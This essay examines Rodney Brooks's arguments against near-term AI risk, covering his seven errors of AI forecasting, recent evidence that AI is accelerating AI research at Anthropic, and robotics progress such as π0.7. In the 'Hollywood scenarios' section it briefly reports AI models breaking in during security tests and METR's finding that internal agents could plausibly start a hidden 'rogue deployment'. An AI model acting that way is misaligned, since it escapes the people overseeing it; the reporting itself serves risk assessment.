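AI company leaders deserve the same scrutiny. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) announced that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had signed, and Amodei signed too. Warning that a product could end the world also advertises its power, and large companies can afford regulations that might ruin a small competitor. Martyn Thomas, an emeritus professor at Gresham College who takes the extinction risk seriously, told the Science Media Centre to watch for "anti-competitive special pleading". In *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* (Prospect, October 2026), Ball argues that the industry has imposed the whole story on the public by cultivating a myth of geniuses whose inventions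 ordinary people can't understand.

This is a good reason to discount what chief executives say, as it is with Raibert's reassurance. It is a weaker reason to discount people who gave up their jobs. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about the dangers. Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, saying that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and still worked there, then put the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Hinton called that estimate "not unreasonable". Ball's better objection is that journalists assumed the people making the technology must know best.

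### What a roboticist's experience is worth

Roboticists do know how much small physical details matter, which programmers can easily miss. Pratt said that years of footsteps had worn down the stairs at the Fukushima nuclear plant, so even a robot with perfect blueprints would have had to adjust. Goldberg explained that tiny errors in sensing or control can make a robot drop an object. A warehouse can tolerate dropping 1% of its packages, but surgery and driving require a far lower error rate. This kind of experience helps in judging how soon machines could run farms, mines and power stations without people.

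Experience with robots is less useful for judging software. A robot that falls over may need repairs, whereas a program that fails can often be rerun within seconds at almost no cost. Experience did not produce reliable dates even for self-driving cars, which depend on both hardware and software. Goldberg ruled out self-driving taxis for a lifetime, while Rus expected self-driving technology to reduce road deaths significantly before 2020, but there were far too few driverless cars by then to do so.

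Another reason for caution is that Winfield, Pratt and Rus all spoke before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, as did Goldberg when he called superintelligent domination science fiction. Their doubts about robot hands need little revision, but their doubts about machine reasoning concerned much weaker systems. People such as Hubinger, who have worked with the newer systems, have better evidence of what the software can do, but no special insight into whether it could keep a power station running without human help.

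## What are the "seven deadly sins" of predicting AI?

They are seven habits of thought that, in Brooks's view, make people expect too much of AI too soon. Brooks listed them on his blog in September 2017, four months before he published his dated forecasts, and MIT Technology Review ran a shorter version on 6 October. He was reacting partly to a MarketWatch story that appeared to predict that robots would cut the number of US grounds and maintenance workers from one million to 50,000 within 10 to 20 years. Brooks wrote that the number of robots doing those jobs at the time was "ZERO".

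He had larger targets too. One was general AI. Another was the Singularity, which he described as AI becoming better than people at AI research and then improving itself beyond anyone's ability to predict. The remaining two were highly capable machines with misaligned values and machines that actively dislike people. Brooks marked each error with the predictions he thought it damaged most:

| Error | Predictions it distorts most, according to Brooks |
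|---|---|
| Over- and underestimating | All four |
| Imagining magic | Singularity, misaligned values, hostile AI |
| Performance versus competence | General AI, Singularity, misaligned values |
| Suitcase words | General AI, Singularity |
| Exponentials | General AI and, above all, the Singularity |
| Hollywood scenarios | Misaligned values, hostile AI |
| Speed of deployment | Singularity, misaligned values, hostile AI |

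### Over- and underestimating

Roy Amara, a co-founder of the Institute for the Future, observed that people tend to overestimate a technology's effects in the short run and underestimate them in the long run. Brooks illustrates Amara's law with GPS. The US military began launching the satellites in 1978 so that it could place bombs precisely. It nearly cancelled the programme several times, and first used GPS for that purpose in 1991. Today GPS helps synchronise the US power grid and track people on parole, uses its designers never considered.

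Brooks thought people had overestimated AI in the 1960s and the 1980s and were doing it again in 2017. He also thought they were probably underestimating its long-term effects, so Amara's law isn't a reason to worry less about the eventual danger. The law also doesn't help much with dates, because its "short run" has no fixed length. Someone who hears a forecast of general AI by 2035 can't use the law to tell whether that date is too early or too late.

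Amara's law also has exceptions. Brooks wrote in his 2015 essay that image-labelling programs performed much better in 2014 than AI practitioners would have predicted five years earlier. Anyone who had applied the law to deep learning in 2009 would have lowered forecasts that were already too low.

### Imagining magic

The science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke's third law of prediction is that any sufficiently advanced technology is indistinguishable from magic. To illustrate this, Brooks imagines bringing Isaac Newton to present-day Cambridge and handing him an iPhone. Newton sees it play a film, light up a dark room and do arithmetic very quickly. Because he doesn't know how it works, he can't tell what it is unable to do. He might expect it to run forever without recharging, or wonder whether it could turn lead into gold.

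Brooks directs this criticism at people who tell him he doesn't understand how powerful general AI will be. He argues that because nobody knows how to build it, nobody knows its limits, so nobody can refute a claim about its power.

Some claims about superintelligence do have this fault. No experiment could count against the claim that a superintelligence would get around every possible safeguard, because any system that failed could be dismissed as not intelligent enough. But much of the case for worry can be checked. Evaluators can measure whether AI is speeding up AI research. Researchers can look for signs that systems gather resources or resist shutdown in order to finish a task, and a long series of very capable systems that never did so would count against Russell's theory. Even superhuman ability can be tested in a particular field. A chess player who can't predict a strong program's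 moves can still predict losing to it, and can test that prediction by playing a game.

Newton's ignorance would also lead him to expect too little. Brooks asks whether Newton would guess that the phone let him talk to people anywhere in the world, and presumably he wouldn't. Not knowing a technology's limits is no reason to assume they are low. Brooks is right that "Nothing in the Universe is without limit", but a limit far above human ability would not protect people from AI.

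One reader objected that a similar argument could dismiss global warming. Brooks replied that global warming had long had data behind it, whereas there was "no evidence at all" that superintelligent machines were possible. This is hard to reconcile with his essay, in which he wrote that general AI was of course possible in principle. Another reader remembered being told as a boy that the universe did not contain enough electrons for a thinking machine. Brooks answered that he liked to think he was such a machine himself. If machines can match people, it would be a strange coincidence if human ability were also their upper limit.

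Clarke's first law holds that a distinguished but elderly scientist who calls something possible is almost certainly right, but one who calls something impossible is very probably wrong. Brooks, then in his early sixties, admitted that he should probably be wary of the part about impossibility.

Clarke's law applies to only part of Brooks's case. He said general AI was distant, not impossible, and the law doesn't cover predictions about timing. It does fit his flat denial that a program like the paper-clip maker could exist "in any version of the real world". Even there, the law is only a saying. People remember Rutherford's "moonshine" because he was wrong, and forget the scientists who correctly told inventors that their perpetual-motion machines would not work. The law is a good reason to ask Brooks for his argument, but it can't show that the argument fails.

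### Performance versus competence

Performance is doing one task well, and competence is the wider ability we would infer from it in a person. When a stranger in a foreign city gives us sensible directions, we assume they can also explain how to pay on the bus, and we are usually right.

Brooks's main example is a photo of people playing Frisbee in a park. Someone who can describe the photo can also say whether a Frisbee is edible and whether a three-month-old could play. The image-labelling programs of 2017 could only produce the description. Brooks later made this point the first of his three laws of AI. As Wladawsky-Berger reports it, people who see an AI system perform a task immediately estimate its competence in related areas, and the estimate is usually "wildly overinflated".

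This was a strong objection to the predictions of 2017. Winning at Go did not bring anyone much closer to a machine that was superhuman at getting things done in a complicated world, and Brooks thought the argument from misaligned values required such a machine.

This argument is weaker against systems that do many long and varied tasks. Success at one task is poor evidence of broader ability because the program may be able to do only that task, but each different task it completes makes this less likely. A current LLM can describe the photo, answer all the Frisbee questions and write the software to sort a thousand similar pictures. Evaluators have also begun to measure a broader range of ability directly, so they have less need to infer it. METR, for example, estimates the length of task that a model is predicted to complete half the time, measured by how long the task would take a person.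 It calls this the model's time horizon. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, the test had 14 tasks that would take a person eight hours or more, and an update in January 2026 raised that number to 31.

The same measurements show where Brooks's warning still applies. METR also publishes the length of task at which a model should succeed four times out of five, which is always much shorter than the length at which it should succeed half the time. A model that can often finish a day's work will therefore fail at some jobs that take a person far less time. The tasks are mostly software engineering, where success is easy to define and the model can check its own work. Anyone who infers from them that a model could run an electricity network, or keep outwitting people who were trying to stop it, is making the leap Brooks described.

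But the distinction gives false comfort when people apply it carelessly. A chess program can beat its opponent even though, as Brooks wrote in 2015, it doesn't know it is outsmarting anybody. Similarly, a system could cause serious harm through a few abilities while lacking most of the competence a person with those abilities would have.

People also infer incompetence from a poor performance. Brooks mentions a hardware-store employee who sends a customer looking for electrical fittings to the garden tools. The customer reasonably concludes that the employee doesn't know the store, because people's abilities tend to be correlated. An AI system's abilities aren't correlated in the same way, so a silly answer to an easy question is weak evidence that it will fail at hard ones. Doubters who cite a chatbot's blunder as proof that AI can't be dangerous are making the reverse of the mistake Brooks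 describes.

### Suitcase words

The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky called words with many different meanings "suitcase words." Brooks's example is "learning." Learning to use chopsticks is very different from learning the tune of a new song, and machine learning in 2017 was different from both. Engineers had to prepare special data and a custom learning structure for each new kind of problem. Someone who read in a headline that a machine had learned something would imagine it absorbing knowledge as easily as a person does, and conclude that general AI was close.

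A good remedy is to replace the word with a description of what the system does and check whether the argument still holds. Russell's argument about badly specified goals still holds, since he can state it using scores and actions without claiming that the machine wants anything.

It is misleading to dismiss a result by citing this error. Mathematicians can disagree about whether a program "reasons" and still agree that its proof is correct. Brooks's description of machine learning is also out of date, because developers now train one LLM that can translate, program and summarise contracts. His list of 22 verbs that mean something totally different for machines includes "intend" and "understand", two ideas he had relied on in 2014 when he set out what a malevolent AI would need.

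### Exponentials

Brooks thinks many people suffer from "exponentialism", the assumption that anything which has grown exponentially, multiplying by the same factor in each equal period, will keep doing so. When he ran CSAIL, he used to show sponsors how much music an iPod costing about $400 could store. Its storage doubled every year, from 10 gigabytes in 2003 to 160 in 2007. Ten more doublings would have given a 2017 iPod about 160,000 gigabytes, but the best iPhone that year had 256.

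Brooks gives three reasons why such a trend can end:

- It reaches a physical limit. Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip, was faltering in 2017 because the components had become so small that quantum effects interfered.
- Customers stop wanting more. An iPod that could hold anyone's whole music collection had no need to grow.
- The process was never exponential. Brooks put AI in this group. The success of deep learning was thirty years in the making and nobody saw it coming, so he regarded it as an isolated event and thought there was no law about how often such events happen.

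These questions are useful for examining any trend, but they can't be used to predict when it will end. In 1965, Gordon Moore had only four data points and extrapolated just ten years ahead. The doubling continued for fifty years, although it slowed from once a year to less than once every two years. A sceptic using Brooks's list in 1965 would have had good reasons to doubt the trend, but would have been wrong for decades.

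Recent measurements of AI mostly show growth speeding up. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to four measures of AI ability and checked how well each curve predicted data it had not been fitted to. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four. METR previously estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months, or slightly more than tripled each year. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the January update, puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, or doubling roughly every three and a half months. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added that the abilities most relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure.

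The most detailed evidence comes from one company. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), evaluators spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

The main measurement behind that estimate is Anthropic's version of an index of AI capabilities. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models reduced the estimate to 1.4. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR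 was confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not explain the change. METR tentatively guessed that help from AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

Brooks's reasons for a trend to stop can be checked against these figures. There is no sign yet that customers have had enough. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculated that the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Part of this rise in the growth rate occurred because Anthropic, which was growing much faster than OpenAI, made up more of the total each year. METR found no obvious research bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, though that is a short period.

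His third reason fits part of the evidence fairly well. Epoch AI attributes the acceleration it found to reasoning models, LLMs trained to work through a problem before answering. That could be another isolated event. *METR Time Horizons* also expects growth to slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) takes up a sizeable share of the computing budget. After that, developers can't expand it much faster than the whole budget grows.

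But growth that isn't exponential may also be faster than exponential, a possibility Brooks doesn't discuss. Shrinking components had sustained Moore's law, and he argued that AI innovation had no similar underlying process to sustain it. AI that helps build better AI could be such a process.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains how it might compound. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. In her account, a model's capability depends on the computing power used to train it multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, doubling the overall pace requires methods to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. She then assumes that researchers' labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, so that

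rate of improvement in methods ∝ √(labour × computing power for experiments).

If the computing power for experiments stays the same, improving methods two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour, the square of the speedup. Discoveries also get harder as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra puts the figure at roughly ten. AI would then help Anthropic's researchers as much as working ten times faster would. She calculates that if stronger models raise that figure further, the naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year.

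This is a much better argument than Brooks's iPod chart because it specifies what drives the growth and what might slow it. But it extrapolates a long way from about one year of data and depends heavily on the assumed formula. Cotra finds some support in Anthropic staff's estimate of their own speed-up, which is about twelvefold, but that shouldn't count for much. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey, partly because METR's own research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Someone applying Brooks's list fairly would take the acceleration seriously but give little weight to the date.

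### Hollywood scenarios

Brooks thinks people who predict that AI will get out of control make the same mistake as some film-makers, who add one astonishing technology to a world that otherwise stays the same. In *Bicentennial Man*, a walking, talking robot serves breakfast to a man reading a printed newspaper. In *Blade Runner*, a detective calls an almost human robot from a coin-operated payphone.

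Brooks argues that superintelligence will not take anyone by surprise, because lesser machines will come first. He expects annoying machines, then grumpy ones, then "somewhat less intelligent and belligerent machines", all before any evil superintelligence. People will gain a lot of experience with these machines and will adjust both the technology and the world around it. He allows that there may be challenges, but not sudden ones.

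So far Brooks has been right that weaker but still troubling systems would come first, and the world has had a warning without a disaster. Claude's break-ins during security tests are one example. METR's *Progress Report* (June 2026) describes a study of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded that AI agents working inside those companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs on its own without people knowing.

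Brooks also claims that people will adapt in time, but to do that they have to notice the warning signs. One of the most important is faster research inside a company, which causes no accident that the public would hear about. METR's November assessment shows how easily outsiders could miss it. Anthropic deserves credit for letting METR in, and METR could publish its main conclusions freely. But the company redacted what METR called "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", to keep other developers from getting information that could speed them up.

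Anthropic's public account was also more reassuring than its private one. Its public report in August acknowledged a considerable speed-up from AI, but put it at less than double. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below two and called it more likely too high than too low, but also said a factor above two was plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but said the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

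Even people looking for a warning sign can look for the wrong one. In May, METR also criticized Anthropic's argument for missing the possibility of a substantial acceleration before AI could do all of the research. Cotra notes that early in November, Anthropic stated in a filing for its share offering that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI. Cotra took METR's assessment to mean that the company had already crossed it. In an amended filing on 10 November, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

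Adapting also takes time. Brooks gave no dates for his annoying and grumpy machines, but his argument holds only if people have enough time between them to learn something and act on it. If capabilities advance twice as fast while legislation and safety testing don't speed up, people have half as long to adapt at each stage. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks AI could be less than a year from fully taking over its own improvement, although he accepts that the estimates could be wrong or progress could hit a bottleneck.

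*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) points out that Amodei called on the industry to slow down while METR was examining the acceleration at his company. It adds that the Trump administration had encouraged AI companies to police themselves. A chief executive's public warning is a form of adaptation, but it doesn't slow development unless he and his competitors act on it.

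METR's assessment covers one company and mostly tasks with clear answers, and it is not evidence that a takeover is near. It matters here because it shows that early warnings can arrive just as Brooks expected and still leave people badly prepared, a distinction he did not make.

In 2017, Boing Boing raised climate change as a counterexample to Brooks, because most of the process happens out of sight until the damage is everywhere. Brooks told a reader who mentioned global warming that the data had existed for a long time. His reply strengthens the counterexample, because if he was right, people had plenty of notice and still responded slowly.

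### Speed of deployment

Brooks says many AI researchers wrongly expect the physical world to change as easily as software, which companies can update within hours at almost no cost. The US Air Force still flies a B-52 model introduced in 1961. Brooks has seen factory computers running Windows 3.0, released in 1990, and one maker of industrial control equipment told him it aimed for three software upgrades every twenty years. He called the idea of a paper-clip machine seizing the world's resources "a nutty fantasy" because he expected people to be dealing with physical wiring for decades.

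Slow adoption of new technology is a serious problem for any scenario in which AI takes control of industry within days, but it is a poor guide when a new system can run on existing equipment. Anthropic's researchers can use a better model to write code or plan experiments without rewiring a factory, even if most other businesses take years to change how they work.

### The list in 2025

Brooks returned to four of the errors in May 2025, in *Parallels between Generative AI and Humanoid Robots*. He attributed the hype about generative AI (systems such as LLMs that produce text and images) to two of the errors, magic and the confusion of performance with competence. He attributed the hype about humanoid robots to the other two, exponentialism and false hopes about the speed of deployment. In his view, the software's human language and the robots' human appearance lure people into believing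 in them.

The criticism of predictions about humanoid robots is convincing. LLM developers could draw on an enormous amount of writing already online, but robot companies have to pay people to perform manual tasks while recording their movements. Somebody also has to build every robot. Rapid progress in software is therefore a bad reason to expect equally rapid progress in robots.

Fluent language probably does make people overrate chatbots, but Brooks's 2025 list of errors about generative AI omits exponentialism, which in 2017 he had considered the worst error behind belief in the Singularity. The trends that now worry people such as Cotra are in generative AI, so the shorter list doesn't address their strongest evidence.

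Earlier that year, in remarks quoted by Wladawsky-Berger, Brooks said that the world was not about to eliminate coding as a job or replace scientists with AI programs. Both statements still hold, but they are weak evidence that AI research will continue at its old pace, because AI can speed up scientists a great deal without replacing them.

Brooks used horses to reassure people in his 2017 essay. In the 2025 essay, he compared building AI from huge amounts of data to "buying a random horse and training it", in the hope that it will behave. He meant this as a contrast with proper engineering, but MIRI could have used the same comparison to explain why it is worried.

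### Using the list fairly

Readers can use some of the errors to test an argument, because these errors point to a missing step that its author could supply. If a forecast assumes exponential growth, a reader can ask what drives the growth and what would stop it. If it infers competence from performance, a reader can ask how closely the tested tasks resemble the predicted ones. Suitcase words can be tested by rewriting the claim without them, and speed of deployment matters whenever a forecast depends on new equipment. The objection about magic is decisive only against unfalsifiable claims. Amara's law and the warning about Hollywood scenarios are reasons for caution, since they describe how forecasts tend to go wrong without identifying a fault in any particular one.

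Brooks wrote at the end of his essay that he could always find two, three or four of these problems in the pundits' arguments. If every forecast contains some of them, finding them doesn't help a reader tell which forecasts will come true.

Doubters can make these errors too, as Brooks's treatment of the groundskeepers shows. A reader pointed out that people could already buy robot lawnmowers. Brooks replied that he had owned one in about 2000, and that looking after commercial grounds was a very different job. He was probably right. But the lack of robots doing a job today is a weak basis for predicting the next 20 years, because the number may not stay at zero. In 2017, no program could understand code as well as a beginning student, and that changed in less than ten years.

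## Does intelligence, or a takeover, need a body?

Brooks's doubts about AI rest on three claims about bodies. He thinks intelligence has to grow out of physical contact with the world. He also thinks machines can learn physical skills only from physical data, and that humanoid-robot companies are collecting the wrong kind. And in 2014 he assumed that a malevolent AI would need hands or other tools that could out-manipulate people. Each claim needs its own test, because a system with no body might be brilliant at mathematics and unable to do manual work, yet still be able to hire people to do it.

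### Robots that react

For years, most researchers built robots that worked out a plan before they moved. They followed the example of Shakey, a mobile robot at the Stanford Research Institute from 1969 to 1972. A computer analysed the pictures from its camera, added what it found to a description of the rooms in symbolic logic, and searched for a series of actions that would reach the goal. In *New Approaches to Robotics* (1991), Brooks pointed out that Shakey worked only because its designers had prepared the rooms, with large painted blocks and dark baseboards that made the edges of the walls easy to find. In the twenty years since, nobody had built a robot that could do all the same things in an ordinary office. Robots that used the same cycle of sensing, modelling, planning and acting often took minutes to complete it once.

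In *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot*, Brooks (1986) proposed building robots in layers instead. Engineers first build and thoroughly debug a complete control system that only avoids contact with objects. They then add a layer that makes the robot wander, another that makes it head for distant places, and so on through eight levels, the last of which reasons about how objects behave. A higher layer can override signals in a lower one, but the lower one keeps running, so the robot still avoids obstacles when the higher layer is too slow to produce an answer. This approach became known as behaviour-based robotics.

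*Elephants Don't Play Chess* (Brooks, 1990) describes how the layers worked in Allen, Brooks's first such robot. The bottom layer treated every sonar echo as a push away from its source. The push weakened with the square of the distance, so a chair one metre away pushed four times as hard as one two metres away, and the sum of all the pushes set the robot's direction. With only this layer, Allen would sit in the middle of a room until somebody approached and then scurry away. The next layer picked a random heading every ten seconds or so and added it to the sum. Two later robots, Tom and Jerry, were toy cars whose whole program fitted on a chip with 256 logic gates. One layer chased moving objects and another avoided collisions. Together they made the cars follow things at a small distance, although no part of the program contained an instruction to do that.

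None of these robots needed a detailed internal description of its surroundings. Brooks wrote that "the world is its own best model" because it is always up to date and contains every detail, though the robot has to sense it in the right way and often enough. He generalized this into the physical grounding hypothesis, which holds that an intelligent system must have its representations grounded in the physical world.

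Brooks supported the claim with the history of life. By his dates, single-celled life appeared about 3.5 billion years ago, humans in roughly their present form 2.5 million years ago, and writing less than 5,000 years ago. More than 99.9% of the history of life had therefore passed before humans arrived. He inferred that language and reason are "rather simple once the essence of being and reacting are available".

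That argument depends on the word "once." The dates fit the idea that reasoning is easy for a creature that can already move and sense, but they fit equally well with the idea that reasoning is easy anyway and evolved late because earlier animals had little use for it. In that case, engineers could build the reasoning first. Brooks considered a similar objection, that symbols were the key invention and AI could start with them, and answered that robots relying on symbols performed worse than physically grounded ones. That was a good reason not to run a robot on symbols in 1990, but it didn't show that reasoning requires a body.

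Other researchers made related objections at the time. Kirsh (1991), in *Today the earwig, tomorrow man?*, agreed that a surprising amount of intelligent activity needs no reasoning, but argued that a creature without concepts is limited in what it can do. Etzioni (1993), in *Intelligence without Robots*, proposed studying "softbots", programs that act inside real software such as the Unix operating system. A softbot has to plan with incomplete information and mix planning with action, but its designers don't have to solve vision and walking first.

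### Situated, embodied, both or neither

In his 1991 paper, Brooks separated two ideas that help sort out this disagreement. A system is situated if it responds to the here and now of its surroundings instead of an abstract description of them. It is embodied if it has a body and experiences the world directly, so that its actions immediately affect its own sensations. An airline reservation system is situated but not embodied, because it responds to thousands of requests a second but only by exchanging messages. The spray-painting robots of the time were embodied and corrected for gravity, but they were not situated, because they repeated the same motions whatever the shape of the object in front of them.

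In January 2026, Brooks gave a new example of each combination:

| | Not embodied | Embodied |
|---|---|---|
| **Not situated** | A program that finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers | A robot that somebody throws into the air, and that moves its limbs to stop itself spinning before a net catches it |
| **Situated** | A robot face that talks with people and suits its words, tone and expression to theirs | Carter, a Robust.AI warehouse robot that avoids people and responds to a light push however heavy its load |

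The talking face is a physical object, but Brooks doesn't really count it as embodied because it doesn't physically interact with its surroundings. He used this distinction to criticize how companies train robots, in what he called the most important sentence of that year's review. He thinks their methods ignore inertia and force or try to cancel them out, which reduces the robots to "apps with legs and arms". His example of a properly embodied machine is his own company's product, so he has a commercial interest in the distinction, but his criticism is specific enough to check.

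### Touch, force and falling over

In his September 2025 essay *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity*, Brooks describes two videos from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden. In one, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the other, she tries again with numbed fingertips. She can still see, and can still feel the forces in her muscles and the rest of her hand, but she fumbles repeatedly, fails to pick up a match that has fallen on the table, and takes four times as long. The hairless skin of a human hand has about 17,000 sensors for light pressure, around 1,000 of them at each fingertip. Other sensors detect the tiny vibrations of an object starting to slip, the stretch of the skin and the tension in the muscles.

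Companies such as Figure and Tesla planned to train humanoids mainly by showing them video of people at work. Tesla's workers wore helmets and backpacks with five cameras while they did jobs such as folding a T-shirt. The videos show where the workers' fingers went but not how hard they pressed.

Supporters of this plan point out that learning from huge amounts of data has already worked for speech, images and text. Brooks replies that engineers prepared the data carefully in all three cases. Speech recognisers, for instance, typically cut sound into frames of about 25 milliseconds and split it into frequency bands, using methods that telephone engineers had developed to preserve what a listener needs. People had been recording and transmitting speech, pictures and writing long before they trained computers on them, but nobody has an equivalent way to record touch and play it back.

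He also thinks the companies are trying to teach their systems the wrong thing. The systems learn a policy, a rule that goes directly from current sensor readings to what the robot should do now. But people often seem to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it as they go.

The match test is good evidence that touch matters to people, but weaker evidence that robots need it. The woman had relied on her fingertips all her life and had no time to learn another method. One of Brooks's readers argued that a machine might learn the same task from other inputs, such as infrared or ultrasound. Brooks answered that he didn't object to those and was only saying that ordinary cameras would not be enough. Another reader mentioned a woman born without a sense of touch who lives independently and works as a law clerk. Brooks replied that her dexterity was very different from what a factory job or nursing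 requires. These answers are reasonable, but they limit his claim to robots that match all human dexterity, and a robot can be useful or dangerous with much less.

Brooks's other objection to humanoids is that they fall over. They balance with powerful motors that correct each wobble, and if a correction fails, the legs may swing with a lot of energy into whoever is nearby. Small humanoids seem fairly safe, but the danger grows quickly with size. If every length grows by a factor *s*, mass grows by *s*³, so a robot twice as tall has eight times the mass.

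Brooks says the energy grows by the same factor, and adds that the true figure could be worse. It is worse even before anyone redesigns the legs, because a toppling robot releases roughly its mass times gravity times the height of its centre of mass. Mass grows as *s*³ and height as *s*, so the energy grows as *s*⁴. A 10 kg robot with its centre of mass 0.45 metres up releases 10 × 9.8 × 0.45, or about 44 joules, when it falls. If every length doubles, its mass becomes 80 kg, its centre of mass rises to 0.9 metres and its fall releases about 706 joules, 16 times as much. The strength of its legs depends on their cross-section, which only quadruples, so they also need to be proportionally thicker and heavier.

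Brooks advises people to stay at least three metres from a full-size walking robot, because it could fall on them. Makers can build lighter robots, but those can't hold up a frail person. This is a strong reason to doubt that humanoids will soon help people out of the bath. It matters much less for a takeover, because a robot working in an empty factory wouldn't injure anyone if it fell.

### What robots could do in 2026

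Physical Intelligence, a robotics AI company, published a partial test of Brooks's scepticism in April 2026. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a single model that controls several kinds of robot. It starts from a Google model trained on images and text, as several earlier systems did, including Google's own Gemini Robotics. A smaller network then turns the camera images and the instruction into short bursts of movement.

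The training data included demonstrations by people operating robots remotely, the robots' own attempts, and videos of people doing tasks. Many of the attempts were poor, and a model trained on a mix of good and bad examples tends to average them. The researchers labelled recordings with their speed, a quality score from 1 to 5 and any mistakes, so that they could later ask the model for fast, high-quality work. In a laundry test, training on a larger but sloppier set of recordings could make a model worse if it was trained without the labels, while a model trained with them kept improving.

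By Brooks's standards, π0.7 has the wrong data and primitive hands. It receives camera images and joint positions but no touch data, and its robots have grippers with two parallel fingers. It can still make espresso, peel vegetables, build a box and replace a bin bag. It often succeeds more than 90% of the time on tasks it has practised, and 60–80% of the time on new tasks or on familiar tasks with an unfamiliar robot.

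π0.7's most striking result was folding a shirt with a pair of heavy industrial arms, for which the company had collected no laundry data. The model succeeded 80% of the time. Ten expert operators controlling the arms remotely succeeded 80.6% of the time. They had an average of 375 hours' experience but had never folded a shirt with those arms. The result is impressive, but the operators were working through an awkward machine, and almost anyone can fold a shirt by hand.

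Robots still have far to go on longer jobs. Physical Intelligence's announcement, *π0.7* (2026), reports that its robot completed only part of the job when told to put a sweet potato in an air fryer. It did much better when a person talked it through each step, and the researchers could then use the recorded instructions to train it to do the job alone. They searched the training data for the source of the robot's knowledge and found two episodes in which a robot closed an air fryer, plus some recordings from a public dataset. Ai and colleagues acknowledge that, with so much training data, it is hard to say which tasks are truly new. That may explain why other accounts of 2026's robots are more pessimistic about work outside their training.

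An 80% success rate is also less useful than it sounds. If a repair takes ten steps, each with an independent 80% chance of success, and the robot can't recover from a mistake, it will finish about 11% of repairs (0.8¹⁰). With a 90% chance at each step, it will finish about 35%.

π0.7 supports the claim that physical skill needs physical data, but not Brooks's whole account of which data. Removing the most varied fifth of its robot recordings hurt its performance on new tasks far more than removing a random fifth did, so practice on many different tasks clearly mattered. Touch mattered less than he might have expected. But folding cloth is a forgiving test. Brooks's colleague Benjie Holson, whom he quotes in the dexterity essay, had already explained that a robot can fold towels by pinching and pulling, with a precision of one to three centimetres and no feeling in its fingers. π0.7 has not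 shown that cameras are enough for lighting a match, or for finding a loose screw behind a panel.

In a 2025 article for Science Robotics, Ken Goldberg estimated that a person would need about 100,000 years to read the text used to train a large language model. At 240 words a minute without sleep, that is about 12.6 trillion words. Robots have far less data to learn from. To collect 100,000 years of robot experience, a company would need to run 10,000 robots around the clock for ten years.

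The comparison is rough because nobody knows how many hours of folding are equivalent to a year of reading. Robots may need less data of their own if they can learn from text, video and other robots, as π0.7 does, or more if movement is harder to learn than language. Goldberg proposes using conventional engineering to make robots good enough to sell, then letting them collect data while they work. In October 2026, Physical Intelligence began letting outside users upload data and fine-tune its latest models for their own robots, so the data gap may start to close as customers put those robots to work.

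### Intelligence without a body

The physical grounding hypothesis has held up poorly, because AI's recent successes in mathematics and software came from systems without bodies. Brooks himself says in the dexterity essay that LLMs became proficient with "none of the long expected grounding in experience in the real world", and that the change was "head spinning" for most researchers, including him.

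LLMs probably get their grounding from the people who wrote their training text, all of whom had bodies. A defender of the view that intelligence needs a body could point this out, but if a machine can get much of the benefit of a body from text, its makers don't have to build it one.

Mathematics is the easiest case for a system without a body, because a proof doesn't depend on physical surroundings. Software is a better test of Brooks's ideas. An AI agent that writes a program, runs it, reads the error message and tries again is situated in his sense, like the airline reservation system. It responds to the current state of its environment, and each action changes what it reads next. *Intelligence without Robots* recommended something similar in 1993, with operating systems and databases as the real-world environments. Brooks may well have been right that an intelligent system benefits from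 constant contact with something that responds to it, but a computer can provide that contact.

Even the progress in robotics fits Brooks's hypothesis poorly. He wanted to start with simple reactions and add reasoning later. Physical Intelligence started with a model that had learned from images and text, then taught it to move. The company also brought back a model of the world. A separate image generator produces pictures of how the scene should look after the next step, and these improved the shirt folding. The robot still checks the real scene through its cameras, as Brooks would want, but it no longer relies only on what they show.

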